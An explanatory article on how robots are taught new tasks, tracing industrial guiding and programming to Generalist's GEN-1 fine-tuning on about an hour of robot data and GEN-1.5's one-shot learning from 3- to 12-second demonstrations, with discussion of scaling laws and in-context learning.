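# Teaching Robots New Tasks: From GEN-1's Hour of Data to GEN-1.5's Seconds-Long Demonstrations

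## What it takes to teach a robot a new task

Teaching a robot means getting it to do a job it has not done before, such as folding a carton or putting a phone into its case. For most of the history of industrial robots, a specialist wrote a program for the job or a worker led the arm through the motion. Researchers now also train neural networks on recordings of the job. In 2026 one company cut the length of those recordings from about an hour to a few seconds, but this made the robots considerably less reliable.

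In April 2026 Generalist, a Californian start-up, reported that its model GEN-1 had reached 99% success rates on several tasks, with about one hour of robot data for each. In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a newer model that can attempt a task after a single 3- to 12-second demonstration, which is a recording of a person or a robot doing the task. GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks.

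GEN-1 failed about once in a hundred attempts and GEN-1.5 about two times in five, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed. GEN-1 folded boxes and serviced robot vacuum cleaners, each more than 200 times in a row, while the GEN-1.5 tests used short actions such as opening a jar or pulling money out of a wallet. The few seconds of demonstration also don't include the preparation, since Generalist had by then been training GEN-1.5 on other physical activity for more than eight months. The way robots used to be taught a job helps explain what work the short demonstration replaces and what work remains.

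### Guiding and programming

*Programmed article transfer*, George Devol's patent behind the first industrial robot, gives the example of a machine that moves nine cartons from a pallet to a conveyor belt. An operator moves the machine's gripping head above the conveyor and records that position as a code on a magnetic drum. The operator then moves the head over the first carton, lowers it, closes the gripper, lifts the carton, carries it across and lets go, recording a code at every stop. The operator repeats these steps for each of the other eight cartons. When the machine later runs alone, it reads the codes back in order. A sensor on the arm travels along a row of notched iron strips, each with its own code, and the arm moves until the code under the sensor matches the code on the drum.

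Devol was competing with machines that ran on cams, specially shaped moving parts so expensive to design that only large-volume jobs justified them. He promised "quick change-over" instead. Changeover is all the work of switching a robot from one job to another, including setup and testing, and shortening it has been a selling point of robots ever since. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How Robots Left the Lab and Started Helping Humans*, Devol filed for the patent in 1954 and his robot, the Unimate, went to work in 1959. The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry, *Patent, "Programmed Article Transfer," 1961*, puts the first Unimate in a General Motors plant in 1961.

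By 1983, Devol's method had become the most widespread way to program a robot. *Robot Programming* (Lozano-Perez, 1983), a survey of the field, calls it guiding. A guided program is a list of joint positions, with signals such as "close the gripper" attached to some of them. Guiding requires no programming skill, and it worked well for spot welding and painting.

The list describes the arm but not the object. If a carton arrives ten centimetres to the left of where the previous one stood during the recording, the arm still travels to the old point and closes on the carton's edge or on air. The operator cannot tell it to look elsewhere in that case, because a guided program has no conditions, loops or calculations.

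Factories mostly dealt with this by keeping everything in its place. The vast majority of robots in use in 1983, Lozano-Perez wrote, had no significant external sensing. Feeders delivered each part to a known position, and purpose-built devices corrected any remaining error in grasping or assembly. Factories had to design and buy this equipment again for each new job, and the expense limited the range of jobs for which a robot was economical.

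The other option was to write a program that used sensors. In Lozano-Perez's example, two arms assemble a pump from parts that arrive on moving belts at random angles. The program has to find the pump's cover with a camera and work out where to grip it. It checks the grasp by comparing the opening of the fingers with the expected width, then lowers the cover until a force sensor in the wrist registers contact. Next, the arm inserts four pins, and if one misses its hole, the arm searches for the hole in a spiral. In many robot programs, most of the statements checked whether an action had worked. Writing such programs took an expert in both programming and sensor-based motion, so the typical factory worker couldn't use this method.

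Generalist contrasts the months that expert programming used to take with the seconds it could take to show its new model a task. That comparison leaves out part of the old work. Guiding had already made it fairly easy to describe a motion by showing it to the robot. Much of the time and money went into feeders, fixtures and error checks, because a robot replaying a recorded motion could not adjust to a misplaced part. A demonstration of a few seconds therefore saves months only if the model can handle misplaced parts and failed grasps by itself.

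Researchers at MIT tried showing a robot the finished result instead of the motion. In their Copy Demo of 1970, a camera viewed a structure of toy blocks and a robot arm built a copy from spare parts. The researchers supplied an example of the structure they wanted rather than a plan (Creative Computing, 1977). Patrick Winston's *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot* describes how the programs divided the work. One turned about a million noisy brightness readings into a line drawing, and another grouped the regions of the drawing into separate blocks. Others worked out which blocks stood on top of or in front of others, and estimated positions and sizes. The last program planned the construction and carried it out. *What's What* (Winston, 1971) also outlines the modules and gives reasons for doing robotics.

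Unlike Devol's machine, which stored a motion without its purpose, the MIT programs inferred the purpose and computed a motion to suit it, so a new arrangement of blocks required no new recording. But the system worked only with white, flat-faced objects, mainly bricks and wedges, and six people had written code for it. Many attempts to get a decent line drawing from the camera failed before two of the six, Thomas Binford and Arnold Griffith, found methods that worked. Extending the approach to zippers or T-shirts would have meant writing new programs for soft objects that change shape.

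### Learning from demonstrations

A neural network can replace those hand-written programs. At each moment it receives an observation, such as the current camera images and joint positions, and produces an action, such as the next small movement of the arm. Roboticists call this mapping a policy and write it π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. A demonstration provides training examples for a policy because it pairs the sensor readings at each moment with what the demonstrator did next. People often record demonstrations by controlling the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation.

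In the simplest form of training, behavioural cloning, the computer feeds the network a recorded observation and compares the resulting action with the recorded one. It then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to shrink the difference. One such update, computed from a batch of data, is called a gradient step. If the recordings show a hand turning a jar lid a quarter turn and the network's output would turn it an eighth, one gradient step moves the output for similar images slightly closer to a quarter turn. According to Generalist, earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of these steps to learn a new task.

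Unlike Devol's drum, a policy responds to where objects are. If the jar stands further to the left, the camera image changes and the robot moves differently. This works only in situations similar enough to the training examples, so a network trained on a few tidy recordings has learned little about what to do when a part slips. In *Foundation Models in Robotics*, a review of over 400 articles, Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) write that explicit programming is efficient in structured, predictable settings but requires reprogramming when they change, while learning methods adapt better but typically require large datasets.

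Foundation models spread the work of collecting those datasets over many tasks. A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera and sensor input into robot motion, and that developers can adapt to many tasks. They first train it at length on broad data, which is called pretraining. They then usually fine-tune it by training it further on data from one task, which changes its weights. GEN-1's pretraining used more than half a million hours of physical activity, which people recorded while wearing low-cost devices. The hour of robot data per task is used for fine-tuning.

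GEN-1 used its hour of data to learn a new embodiment as well as a new task. An embodiment is the particular body that acts, with its arms, hands, cameras and joints. A person who folds a box while wearing a recording device has one embodiment, and a pair of robot arms folding the same box has another, with a different reach and different fingers. GEN-1's pretraining data contained no robots, so the model had to adapt to the robot's body and to the task at the same time, as Generalist noted.

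GEN-1.5 can learn a new task without fine-tuning, though at the lower success rate. An operator loads a recorded demonstration into the model's context window, which holds the last 30 seconds of input that the model can use to choose its next motion. A 10-second demonstration leaves 20 seconds for the robot's own running observations. Doing a new task from an example in the context window, with the weights unchanged, is called in-context learning. For instance, a person records a demonstration of putting a marker into a cup with a pair of handheld grippers, the operator loads the recording, and the robot puts a marker into a cup. Generalist calls the recording a physical prompt.

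*In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that where a robot stores a new task has practical consequences. Fine-tuning stores the task in the model's weights, while in-context learning keeps it in the input, and this affects how long the task is retained and how it can be removed. Deleting the marker-and-cup recording from GEN-1.5's context window returns the model to its state before the demonstration, provided nothing else in the window conveys the task.

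The goal of teaching a robot from one example, in its present form, dates to *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017). The robot was to carry out a new task after one demonstration, even when the objects started in different places. Each task was a different arrangement of blocks, such as eight blocks in four towers of two. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* added the demonstration d to the policy's inputs, which gives π(a | o, d). Fine-tuning changes π, while in-context learning changes only d. The network was trained directly for one-shot imitation by receiving one demonstration and predicting the actions in a second demonstration of the same task. Generalist instead pretrained GEN-1.5 on continuous stretches of ordinary activity, without pairing demonstrations in this way.

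Duan and colleagues also separated two problems in teaching robots: dexterity, which is how to approach, grasp and place objects, and communication, which is how to convey the intent of the task so that the robot can repeat it from a new starting point. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a packing robot may already be able to grasp every part but still need a demonstration to show it the order in which to pack them.

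A few seconds of recording can plausibly tell a robot which task to do, but it is much harder to see how they could teach it the physical skill it needs. The journalist Li Yuan (2026) argued in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that 3 to 12 seconds cannot teach a robot from scratch how to grasp and control an object, and can only tell it what to do now. Generalist similarly describes learning from so little data as "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If that is right, the dexterity comes from pretraining, and the method would probably do worst on tasks whose movements are unlike any in the pretraining data.

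Li Yuan reported that Ted Xiao, a researcher who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, described learning a new task from one demonstration as robotics' long-sought "holy grail" and considered GEN-1.5 the best result so far toward that goal.

### Generalist AI

In 2024, Pete Florence, Andy Zeng and Andrew Barry founded Generalist AI, which is based in San Mateo, California. Florence is chief executive, Zeng chief scientist and Barry chief technology officer, according to The Robot Report's *Generalist raises $400M to scale its general-purpose AI models* (2026). The company trains models for robots of many shapes and does not make its own humanoid. In June 2026 it announced $400 million of new funding led by Radical Ventures, and Generalist's *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI* put the total raised at more than $500 million. The company has released three models: GEN-0 in November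 2025, GEN-1 in April 2026 and GEN-1.5 in August 2026. It presented GEN-0 as evidence that robot models improve predictably with more data and computing power.

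## Teaching with hours of data: GEN-0 and GEN-1

Before GEN-1.5, teaching a Generalist robot a new task took five stages. The company pretrained a model on recordings of people handling objects, collected data on the new task, fine-tuned the model on that data, let the robot improve through practice, and then ran the model on the robot. GEN-1's hour of robot data comes from the second stage.

### Recording people at work

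People made the pretraining recordings with wearable pincers, which Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) calls "data hands". The pincers capture video and small hand movements while the wearer does laundry or packs a box. In Automated's podcast interview *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026), Generalist's chief technology officer said the company preferred the pincers to teleoperation because people can wear them anywhere, while teleoperation needs a working robot and a power supply at every recording site. People also move faster with the pincers, because a teleoperator works with delays, a poor view and no sense of touch.

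Finding people to wear them was harder. Generalist first mailed out devices with instructions such as "do your laundry", and many recipients were too confused to take part. It later worked through partners with large workforces. Some wearers got extra pay for using the device during their normal jobs, and others got paid to wear it and do whatever they liked. Barry told Automated that the company spent most of its first year collecting data, and built robots then only to check that the recordings were good enough to transfer.

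By November 2025 the collection held 270,000 hours from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces and was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week, according to Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026 it had passed half a million hours, or about 250 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Generalist says it pretrained both GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data. This seems slightly inconsistent with the GEN-0 announcement, which described a network of "data collection devices and robots", but both statements can be true if the robots supplied only task data.

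Generalist pretrained models on eight datasets and found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. In one case, combining two types of recording from the same partner made prediction error on dexterous tasks about 3% higher than with either type alone. The company also checked whether each model's sampled actions resembled actions people had taken, because a bad policy can still have a low average error. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the motion with the lowest average error goes straight into the cup.

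The models also had to be large enough to use the data. GEN-0 versions with one billion parameters soon stopped improving during training, a problem known as ossification, while versions with seven billion kept getting better. Generalist's *beyond world models* (2026) explains that about 99% of GEN-1's parameters were trained from scratch. Many other robot models start from a network already trained on images and text from the web. Barry said that an early attempt to drop the remaining 1% had made the model worse, and that the company had not tried again since the dataset grew.

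### From task data to a working robot

The pretraining data covers many activities, but not a partner's task done with that partner's parts. Generalist therefore sets up partners' tasks in its own offices, sometimes with the exact parts, and records data there.

*How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning* (Mitchell, 2026), by an investor who writes about robotics, describes one version of this process, as explained by an engineer at the company. In a July 2026 project that fitted GEN-1 with new tools such as spatulas, screwdrivers and a tape dispenser, staff first recorded two to 80 hours of people using each tool. They trained the model on those recordings alone, ran it on a robot and recorded four to 80 minutes of the robot using the tool. For the tape dispenser, the engineer collected about 50 perfect robot attempts, which came to four minutes of data. The resulting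 model could use the dispenser up to ten times in a row.

Fine-tuning copies mistakes as readily as skill, so the recordings need care. Barry told Automated that some robots had learned to miss an object first and then pick it up, because the person in the recordings had often missed and tried again. Discarding every such recording would also remove examples of how to recover from a miss.

Sometimes a single step needs more data. In one task the robot had to stuff a hose into a foam pad, but the original recordings lacked a movement it needed. Barry repeated that movement for about two hours and trained a model overnight, and the next day the robot could do it. He called this "programming via data collection". It required no code, but someone had to identify the missing movement.

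After fine-tuning, GEN-1 also learns through reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task, each attempt is scored, and the computer adjusts the weights to make actions from the better attempts more likely. This can reward a faster fold that nobody demonstrated, whereas behavioural cloning trains the robot to copy the demonstrator and so offers no direct way to do better. Generalist also lists "multimodal human guidance" among its methods but doesn't describe what people do.

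The last stage is running the model, which has to keep producing movements while new camera images arrive. At this stage, GEN-1 uses techniques that improve its performance without changing the weights, so the company considers it more accurate to call GEN-1 a system than a model.

### Why pretraining can replace task data

Generalist used GEN-0 to test whether more pretraining helps a model learn more from the same amount of task data. It pretrained copies of the model on different amounts of data, then fine-tuned each copy on the same 16 sets of tasks, which included building with Lego and packing fast food. It then measured each copy's next-action prediction error, the gap between the movement the model predicts and the movement in a recording held back from training. The error fell on all 16 sets as the pretraining data grew. Different people had recorded the pretraining and task data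 in different places, so the improvement did not come simply from repeating scenes the models had already seen.

Generalist then ran some of the models on real robots in blind comparisons. With only 5.6 hours of task data, the models with more pretraining succeeded more often. The highest success rates, which reached 99% in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining data with the full set of more than 550 hours of task data. As of November 2025, pretraining made task data more valuable, but the models still needed a lot of it.

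The company summarised the trend in a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the amount of data:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the prediction error after fine-tuning on a fixed amount of task data, and D is the amount of pretraining data, counted in recorded action sequences. The constants D_c and α come from fitting the curve to measurements. D_c sets the overall level of the error, and α sets how fast the error falls as D grows. Each doubling of D multiplies the error by 2^−α.

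An invented example, with D in hours for simplicity, shows how pretraining data can replace some task data. Suppose that α is 0.3 and D_c is 468 hours when a company fine-tunes on 10 hours of task data. With 100,000 hours of pretraining data, the error is (468/100,000)^0.3, or about 0.20. With a million hours, it is about 0.10. Suppose also that the company could reach 0.10 by keeping the 100,000 hours of pretraining data and collecting 100 hours of task data instead of 10. Then 900,000 more hours of pretraining data would reduce the error as much as 90 more hours of task data.

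The extra pretraining is worth its cost only if the company teaches many tasks, because it pays for pretraining once but for task data every time. If an hour of each costs the same, the two options break even at 10,000 tasks, where saving 90 hours of task data per task offsets the 900,000 extra hours of pretraining data. If robot data costs ten times as much per hour, they break even at 1,000 tasks.

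GEN-0's formula holds the task data fixed, so the example had to assume what more of it would do. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a formula to language models that includes both kinds of data:

L(p, f) = (A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E

In this version p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of task data, and E is the error that no amount of data removes. A, α and β are fitted constants. G is the "transfer gap", the part of the bracket that would remain after unlimited pretraining. Solving for the task data needed to reach a target error L gives

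f = [(A·p^−α + G) / (L − E)]^(1/β)

More pretraining shrinks the bracket, which reduces f. The reduction can be large because β is usually small, which makes the exponent 1/β large. Barnett's fitted values of β ranged from 0.059 to 0.228. If β is 0.1, shrinking the bracket by 20% multiplies f by 0.8^10, which cuts the task data needed by almost 90%.

The saving shrinks to zero as the bracket approaches G. Barnett estimated G at 0.166 for a language model learning from new mathematics papers, and at 2.570 for one learning from an encyclopedia of made-up people, whose lives could not have appeared in its pretraining data. A robot probably faces similar gaps. For example, no quantity of household recordings contains one factory's rule about which part goes in which tray. GEN-0's formula has no term for such a gap. Taken literally, it predicts that the error would approach zero with enough pretraining,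 so it can describe the error well only over some range.

Other groups have found the same general trend, which makes Generalist's claim easier to believe. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video that people filmed with head-mounted cameras. Each doubling of the data reduced the prediction error by about the same amount, and success on a real robot rose as the error fell. In GEN-0's formula, each doubling reduces the error by a constant percentage instead, but the two curves look similar over a modest range. In *HumanScale* (2026), the error after robot training fell steadily as the human data used for pretraining grew from 100 to 5,000 hours.

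*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) isolates the effect of human data particularly well. The researchers varied the amount from none to 7,831 hours and kept the robot data, training steps and task demonstrations the same. Success on four real tasks rose with every increase. According to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), another group has scaled human-video pretraining to a million hours with its model Dyna-2 and still reports gains.

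### GEN-1's results

In April 2026, Generalist compared three models on the same tasks: a version of GEN-0 trained from scratch on each task, the pretrained GEN-0 from November 2025, and GEN-1.

| Task | From scratch | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

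The first two columns are good evidence that pretraining helps, because the main difference between those models is whether they were pretrained. Pretraining raised average success by 45 percentage points. The further 35-point gain from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to explain. GEN-1 had about twice as much pretraining data, but Generalist also credits more computing power, better pretraining methods, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. The company did not publish tests that remove these one at a time, so nobody outside it can tell how much the extra data contributed.

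GEN-1 also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, folded 86 T-shirts and sorted car parts into kits for over an hour, all without human intervention. Unbroken runs like these provide less information about rare failures than they may seem to.

GEN-1 was also faster. It folded a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0, a model from the rival company Physical Intelligence, each took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. These times start when the robot touches the box to fold it and stop when the fold is done, so they exclude fetching and stacking. GEN-1 put a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. In some cases GEN-1 worked faster than the people who had demonstrated the task, which its developer attributes partly to learning from experience.

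The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* pointed out that box folding was the only direct comparison with another laboratory's model. Generalist's 86 T-shirts, for example, are hard to compare with Physical Intelligence's laundry demonstration, in which a robot folded various clothes in an unfamiliar home. The newsletter found the laundry demonstration more impressive as a test of novelty, but credited Generalist with the widest range of simple, dexterous tasks.

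In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0's performance with a tenth of the task data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps. Under Barnett's formula, with α at 0.3 and no transfer gap, doubling pretraining could produce that reduction by itself if β were about 0.09, which is within the range he found for language. But the pretraining methods also changed, so the tenfold reduction does not show how much an extra hour of human recordings helps.

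### What the hour includes and leaves out

GEN-1 has to learn both the robot's body and the task from its hour of robot data. If each demonstration of box folding took about 34 seconds, the time GEN-0 took to fold a box, an hour would hold roughly 100 of them. From those, the model has to learn how the arms respond to commands, how far they reach, and how cardboard bends.

Other researchers have trained models to control the robot's body and to do the task in separate stages, which gives some idea of how much the body matters. In *Motus2* (2026), a model with no pretraining on human data failed every attempt at five tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb. Pretraining on human data raised average success to 51%, and adding a stage of robot training before the task-specific training raised it to 84%. Zheng and colleagues used a similar stage with about 50 hours of human data and four hours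 of robot data, spread over 344 tabletop tasks. Pretraining on human data evidently leaves a gap, but a few hours of robot data can close much of it.

Generalist also narrows the gap by building both the wearable device and the robot's gripper, and making them similar so that the recordings resemble what the robot will later see and do. The model has more to learn for unfamiliar tools. Generalist's *towards machines with a thousand hands* measures this by subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones and comparing the size of the difference with the size of the pretrained weights. Across the tools in the July project, the weights changed by 2.5% to 11.4%, and a power screwdriver required a larger change than tongs.

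The phrase "robot data" may also exclude some of the task data. In the July project, between two and 80 hours of human recordings came before the few minutes on the robot. The company has not said whether the April results also used human recordings of the same tasks, which would bring the total task data to more than an hour. It also has not said whether the hour includes the robot's practice attempts during reinforcement learning.

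The hour of data also doesn't include the work of engineers and supervisors. Someone has to choose which recordings to keep, notice when a robot has learned to miss, and decide how long to train. The screwdriver task failed at first because the engineer had not trained the model for long enough. Generalist has not published the staff time or computing cost of getting a task to 99%, so it is impossible to say how much GEN-1 reduced the total cost of a changeover.

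For NVIDIA's GTC conference in March 2026, Generalist agreed to run GEN-0 on a type of robot the company had never used. Generalist's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo* reports that the robot was packing boxes in the Boston office two days after it arrived. Staff then shipped it to California, had it working again within a day and spent three more working days on preparation. The robot needed no data from the exhibition hall and performed there as it had in the offices. This is very fast for industrial automation, but it still took days of skilled work, and Generalist was setting up its own demonstration rather than fitting a robot into another company's production line.

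Generalist acknowledges that not every task it tried with GEN-1 reached 99% success, and that some jobs would need higher success rates or speeds before a robot was useful. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asked whether nearly all the attempted tasks reached 99%, or half, or a fifth. The company has not said, so a customer with a new task cannot tell from the published results how likely an hour of robot data is to be enough.

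The company said it planned to keep reducing the amount of robot data needed per task, which it calls X, while raising performance. It described 99% success from roughly an hour of robot data as a milestone toward robots that need no task data. X is easy to measure, but it excludes human recordings and engineering work, so a lower X does not necessarily mean less work overall.

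## Teaching GEN-1.5 with one demonstration of a few seconds

GEN-1.5 can learn a new task without any robot data, because a person can record the only demonstration by hand. Its developers do not know exactly why this works.

### From recording to attempt

One task Generalist has shown is unzipping a pencil pouch. To teach it, a person unzips a pouch once with a pair of handheld grippers, in 3 to 12 seconds. The person can instead use a rollout, an attempt by the robot itself under the model's control, as the demonstration.

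The operator uses a drag-and-drop interface to pick the recording and place it in the model's context window. If the recording lasts eight seconds, the remaining 22 seconds of the window hold the robot's live observations, and each new observation replaces the oldest. The model uses everything in the window to produce the next stretch of motion, at 100 points per second.

The pouch in front of the robot may lie at a different angle from the one in the recording. GEN-1.5 therefore has to infer that the goal is to open the pouch, find the zip in its own camera images, and adjust its pull as new images arrive.

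The short window also limits how much of its own attempt the model has access to. In this example, a failed first pull would drop out of the window after 22 seconds, and the model could repeat the mistake.

The operator changes the task by giving the model a different recording. In a live video from Generalist, the operator prompts the model first to unzip a pouch and then to take money out of it. The model switches tasks very quickly, though someone still has to put the right objects within reach. Harvey notes in *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (2026) that the learning does not persist, so anyone who wants the robot to unzip pouches again next week has to keep the recording and reload it.

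### How often it works

GEN-1.5 averaged 59% success across ten tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The tasks included handling zips, jars and wallets. Generalist describes them as simple and the success rates as modest.

Generalist does not explain what the standard deviation measures. If it is the spread between the ten tasks, a standard deviation of 10 points means that no task's success rate can be more than about 30 points from the mean. Every task would then have succeeded between roughly 29% and 89% of the time, so none would have failed completely or come close to GEN-1's 99%. Generalist has not published the number of attempts per task or how often the robot succeeded without a demonstration, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 59% is due to the demonstration.

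Generalist says that skills learned from a prompt are also more brittle than fine-tuned ones, although the robot can handle some disturbances and sometimes recovers from its mistakes. Brief fine-tuning on about five minutes of data per task raised the average to 83%. In some cases, however, prompting the model worked better than one to five gradient steps on the same demonstration data.

Letting the robot try again might help too. If each attempt had an independent 59% chance of success, the robot would succeed at least once in two attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.41²), also matching the earlier figure. But attempts with the same prompt are probably not independent, because a robot that misread the demonstration would probably misread it again. A second attempt may well succeed if the robot's fingers had only slipped off the zip. Generalist has not reported how many failures had each cause.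 The robot would also have to detect that it had failed, and the first attempt would have to leave the pouch in a usable state.

### Why the result surprised its developers

Generalist came to the method by steadily reducing the amount of fine-tuning. As pretraining went on, the model could learn new tasks from hundreds of gradient steps, then tens, then one, and the company then tried skipping fine-tuning altogether.

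Robots had learned tasks from single demonstrations before GEN-1.5. Edward Johns and his team taught a robot a thousand tasks in a day with one demonstration each, partly by breaking the tasks down, as the robotics writer Chris Paxton recounts in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (2026). The same group's Instant Policy learned in simulation to perform pick-and-place tasks from demonstrations. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) lists other approaches, such as reducing a demonstration to key points that an ordinary language model can read, or training a policy to continue sequences of demonstrations.

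Those systems were built or trained to use demonstrations, but Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 was not. The company says it did not change the architecture to encourage in-context learning, add training objectives to encourage improvisation, or use meta-learning, which trains a model on many small learning problems so that it becomes able to learn quickly from little data.

The form of the prompt was also new to the model. Its pretraining recordings were continuous, with each moment following from the one before, but a physical prompt jumps from one scene to another. For example, handheld grippers open a pouch on somebody's desk, and then a robot's cameras show a closed pouch on a different table. The model could easily have produced useless motion, and Generalist wrote that it had not expected "any measurable competence at all".

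Paxton is enthusiastic about GEN-1.5, but he doubts that in-context learning generally arises naturally in robot models the way it did in language models. He thinks developers often have to train for it specifically. If Generalist's account is complete, GEN-1.5 is an exception and must have gained the ability from something in its ordinary pretraining data.

### Two possible explanations

Generalist offers two hypotheses about the data, both by analogy with language models. One concerns how often things occur in physical work, which may be both bursty and Zipfian. Data is bursty if related items come in clusters. The word "zipper" is missing from most documents but may appear ten times in one about sewing. Similarly, someone doing laundry handles shirts for ten minutes and then none for days. Data is Zipfian if a few items are very common and many are rare, with the second most common appearing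 about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. People grasp objects constantly, for example, but rarely thread a needle.

In 2022, Chan and colleagues tested the effect of such patterns by training models to predict the label of an image after a series of labelled images. According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), models trained on bursty data learned to use the examples in front of them, those trained on data without bursts stored the answers in their weights, and those trained on Zipfian data learned to do both. A plausible reason is that a model has few chances to memorise a rare item, but if rare items come in bursts, the last few examples are a good guide to the next.

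The other hypothesis is that physical work repeats itself. In Li Yuan's example, someone who has tightened one screw usually has another to tighten. A model predicts the next motion better if it detects the cycle and continues it. A physical prompt may then resemble one finished cycle, with the live scene as the start of the next.

Language models contain parts that do something similar. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current item and predicts whatever came after it last time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) relates the formation of these parts to two quantities in the training text:

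P(A, B, …, A) and P(B | A, B, …, A)

The first is how often an item A, once followed by B, appears again in the same context. The second is the probability that B follows it again. In a workshop, A could be picking up a screw and B driving it in. Induction heads were absent or very weak when the context was only 32 items long, so the researchers suspected a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 for the first quantity and between 0.1 and 0.15 for the second. They also note that the bursts in Chan's experiments effectively raised both quantities. Generalist's two hypotheses may therefore be largely the same explanation.

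If repetition is the cause, the length of the window during pretraining should matter. In a 30-second window, a person who tightens a screw every five seconds does so six times, but a person who needs 40 seconds to fold a shirt doesn't finish even once. The model would get plenty of practice at continuing short actions and almost none at continuing long ones. This would fit the success of short prompts, but Generalist has not reported whether success fell as demonstrations got longer. Lengthening the window might not be enough, because longer contexts slow the formation of induction heads in language models, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025).

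Neither hypothesis has direct evidence from robots yet. Generalist says only that its data "may exhibit" these patterns, and it has not published measurements of them. The evidence from language also may not carry over to robots. A word repeats exactly, but two turns of a screwdriver never produce the same images and movements, so the model would first have to recognise them as the same action. A direct test would be to pretrain one model on the ordinary recordings and another on the same amount of data without the repeated cycles, then compare how well each learns from a prompt.

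Repetition alone might also produce a model that only copies. If the previous cycle is always the right guide, the model never has to learn to tell whether an example is relevant. *Contrast Matters* found that language models learn to use examples, rather than copy from them indiscriminately, when some examples in a context are more relevant to the task than others. Ordinary work may contain some of this contrast, for instance when a person stops packing boxes to answer the phone. How much of it was in GEN-1.5's training data, and whether it helped, is unknown.

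In work on language models, Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that in-context learning can fade as training continues, with the model coming to rely on its weights instead. The prediction error of Generalist's model kept falling over more than eight months of pretraining, but that does not guarantee that one-shot success will keep rising.

Li Yuan reported that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, one of Generalist's investors, also thinks repetition in human data is probably important. Fan adds a second factor, the many moments when people fumble, adjust and carry on. Such moments could explain why the robot recovers from errors not shown in the demonstration.

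### Chained, simulated and bare-hand prompts

Generalist has also tried more unusual prompts. It has published examples for all of them but no success rates, so the examples show that these prompts can work, but not how often.

In one example, the operator places two recordings in the window together, one of unzipping the pouch and one of taking out the money. A person or robot made each recording separately. The robot performs the first task and moves straight on to the second. In between, it changes its position and grip, recovers from errors and switches hands, none of which appears in either recording.

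Generalist suggests that people could build longer jobs this way from a small library of short recordings, instead of demonstrating each whole job. The window limits this for now. Two 12-second demonstrations leave six seconds for live observations, and three 10-second ones fill it. Errors would also accumulate. If each step succeeded 59% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of two would succeed about 35% of the time and a chain of four about 12%. The real figures could be better or worse, depending on how well the model handles the transitions between steps.

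A prompt can also come from a simulator, where a scripted program, a trained software agent or a person controlling a virtual robot performs the task. The real robot then attempts it with different hands and with objects of different sizes in new positions. Developers usually use simulation to train a policy on a task before running it on a real robot. GEN-1.5 had no training on the task in simulation or on a real robot, and its pretraining data contained no simulation. The example is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model can, at least sometimes, follow a demonstration despite differences in appearance.

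The practical benefit is less clear. Generalist says that some tasks no longer need physically collected demonstrations, but it does not say which. Someone also has to build the simulated scene, which for a single pouch would probably take longer than picking up the grippers and unzipping it. Simulation would make more sense for a company that already has a virtual model of its production line, or that wants to use software to generate many demonstrations and find which work best as prompts.

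Generalist provides the least evidence for teaching with bare hands. "In some cases", the company writes, a person can perform a task with their own hands in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot can reproduce it immediately. This would be the most convenient form of teaching, since it requires no recording device. It is also harder for the model, because a video of a hand lacks the movement data that the handheld grippers record, which is close to what the robot has to produce. The model has to work out from images alone how its own grippers can achieve the same result as five fingers. Generalist does not explain what the model receives in place of the recorded movements, or name the tasks for which this worked.

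### The comparison with GPT-3

The title of Generalist's announcement echoes *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3. That paper popularised teaching a model through examples in its input. It compared zero-shot attempts, in which the model received only an instruction, with one-shot attempts after a single example and few-shot attempts after as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

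Generalist puts GPT-3's average accuracy across a broad range of language tasks at roughly 45% with one example and up to about 65% with around 100. GEN-1.5's 59% after one demonstration is higher than GPT-3's one-example figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because answering a trivia question and opening a jar have no common scale of difficulty. Generalist also chose the ten short tasks in its test, while the GPT-3 paper's overall comparison covered 42 benchmarks.

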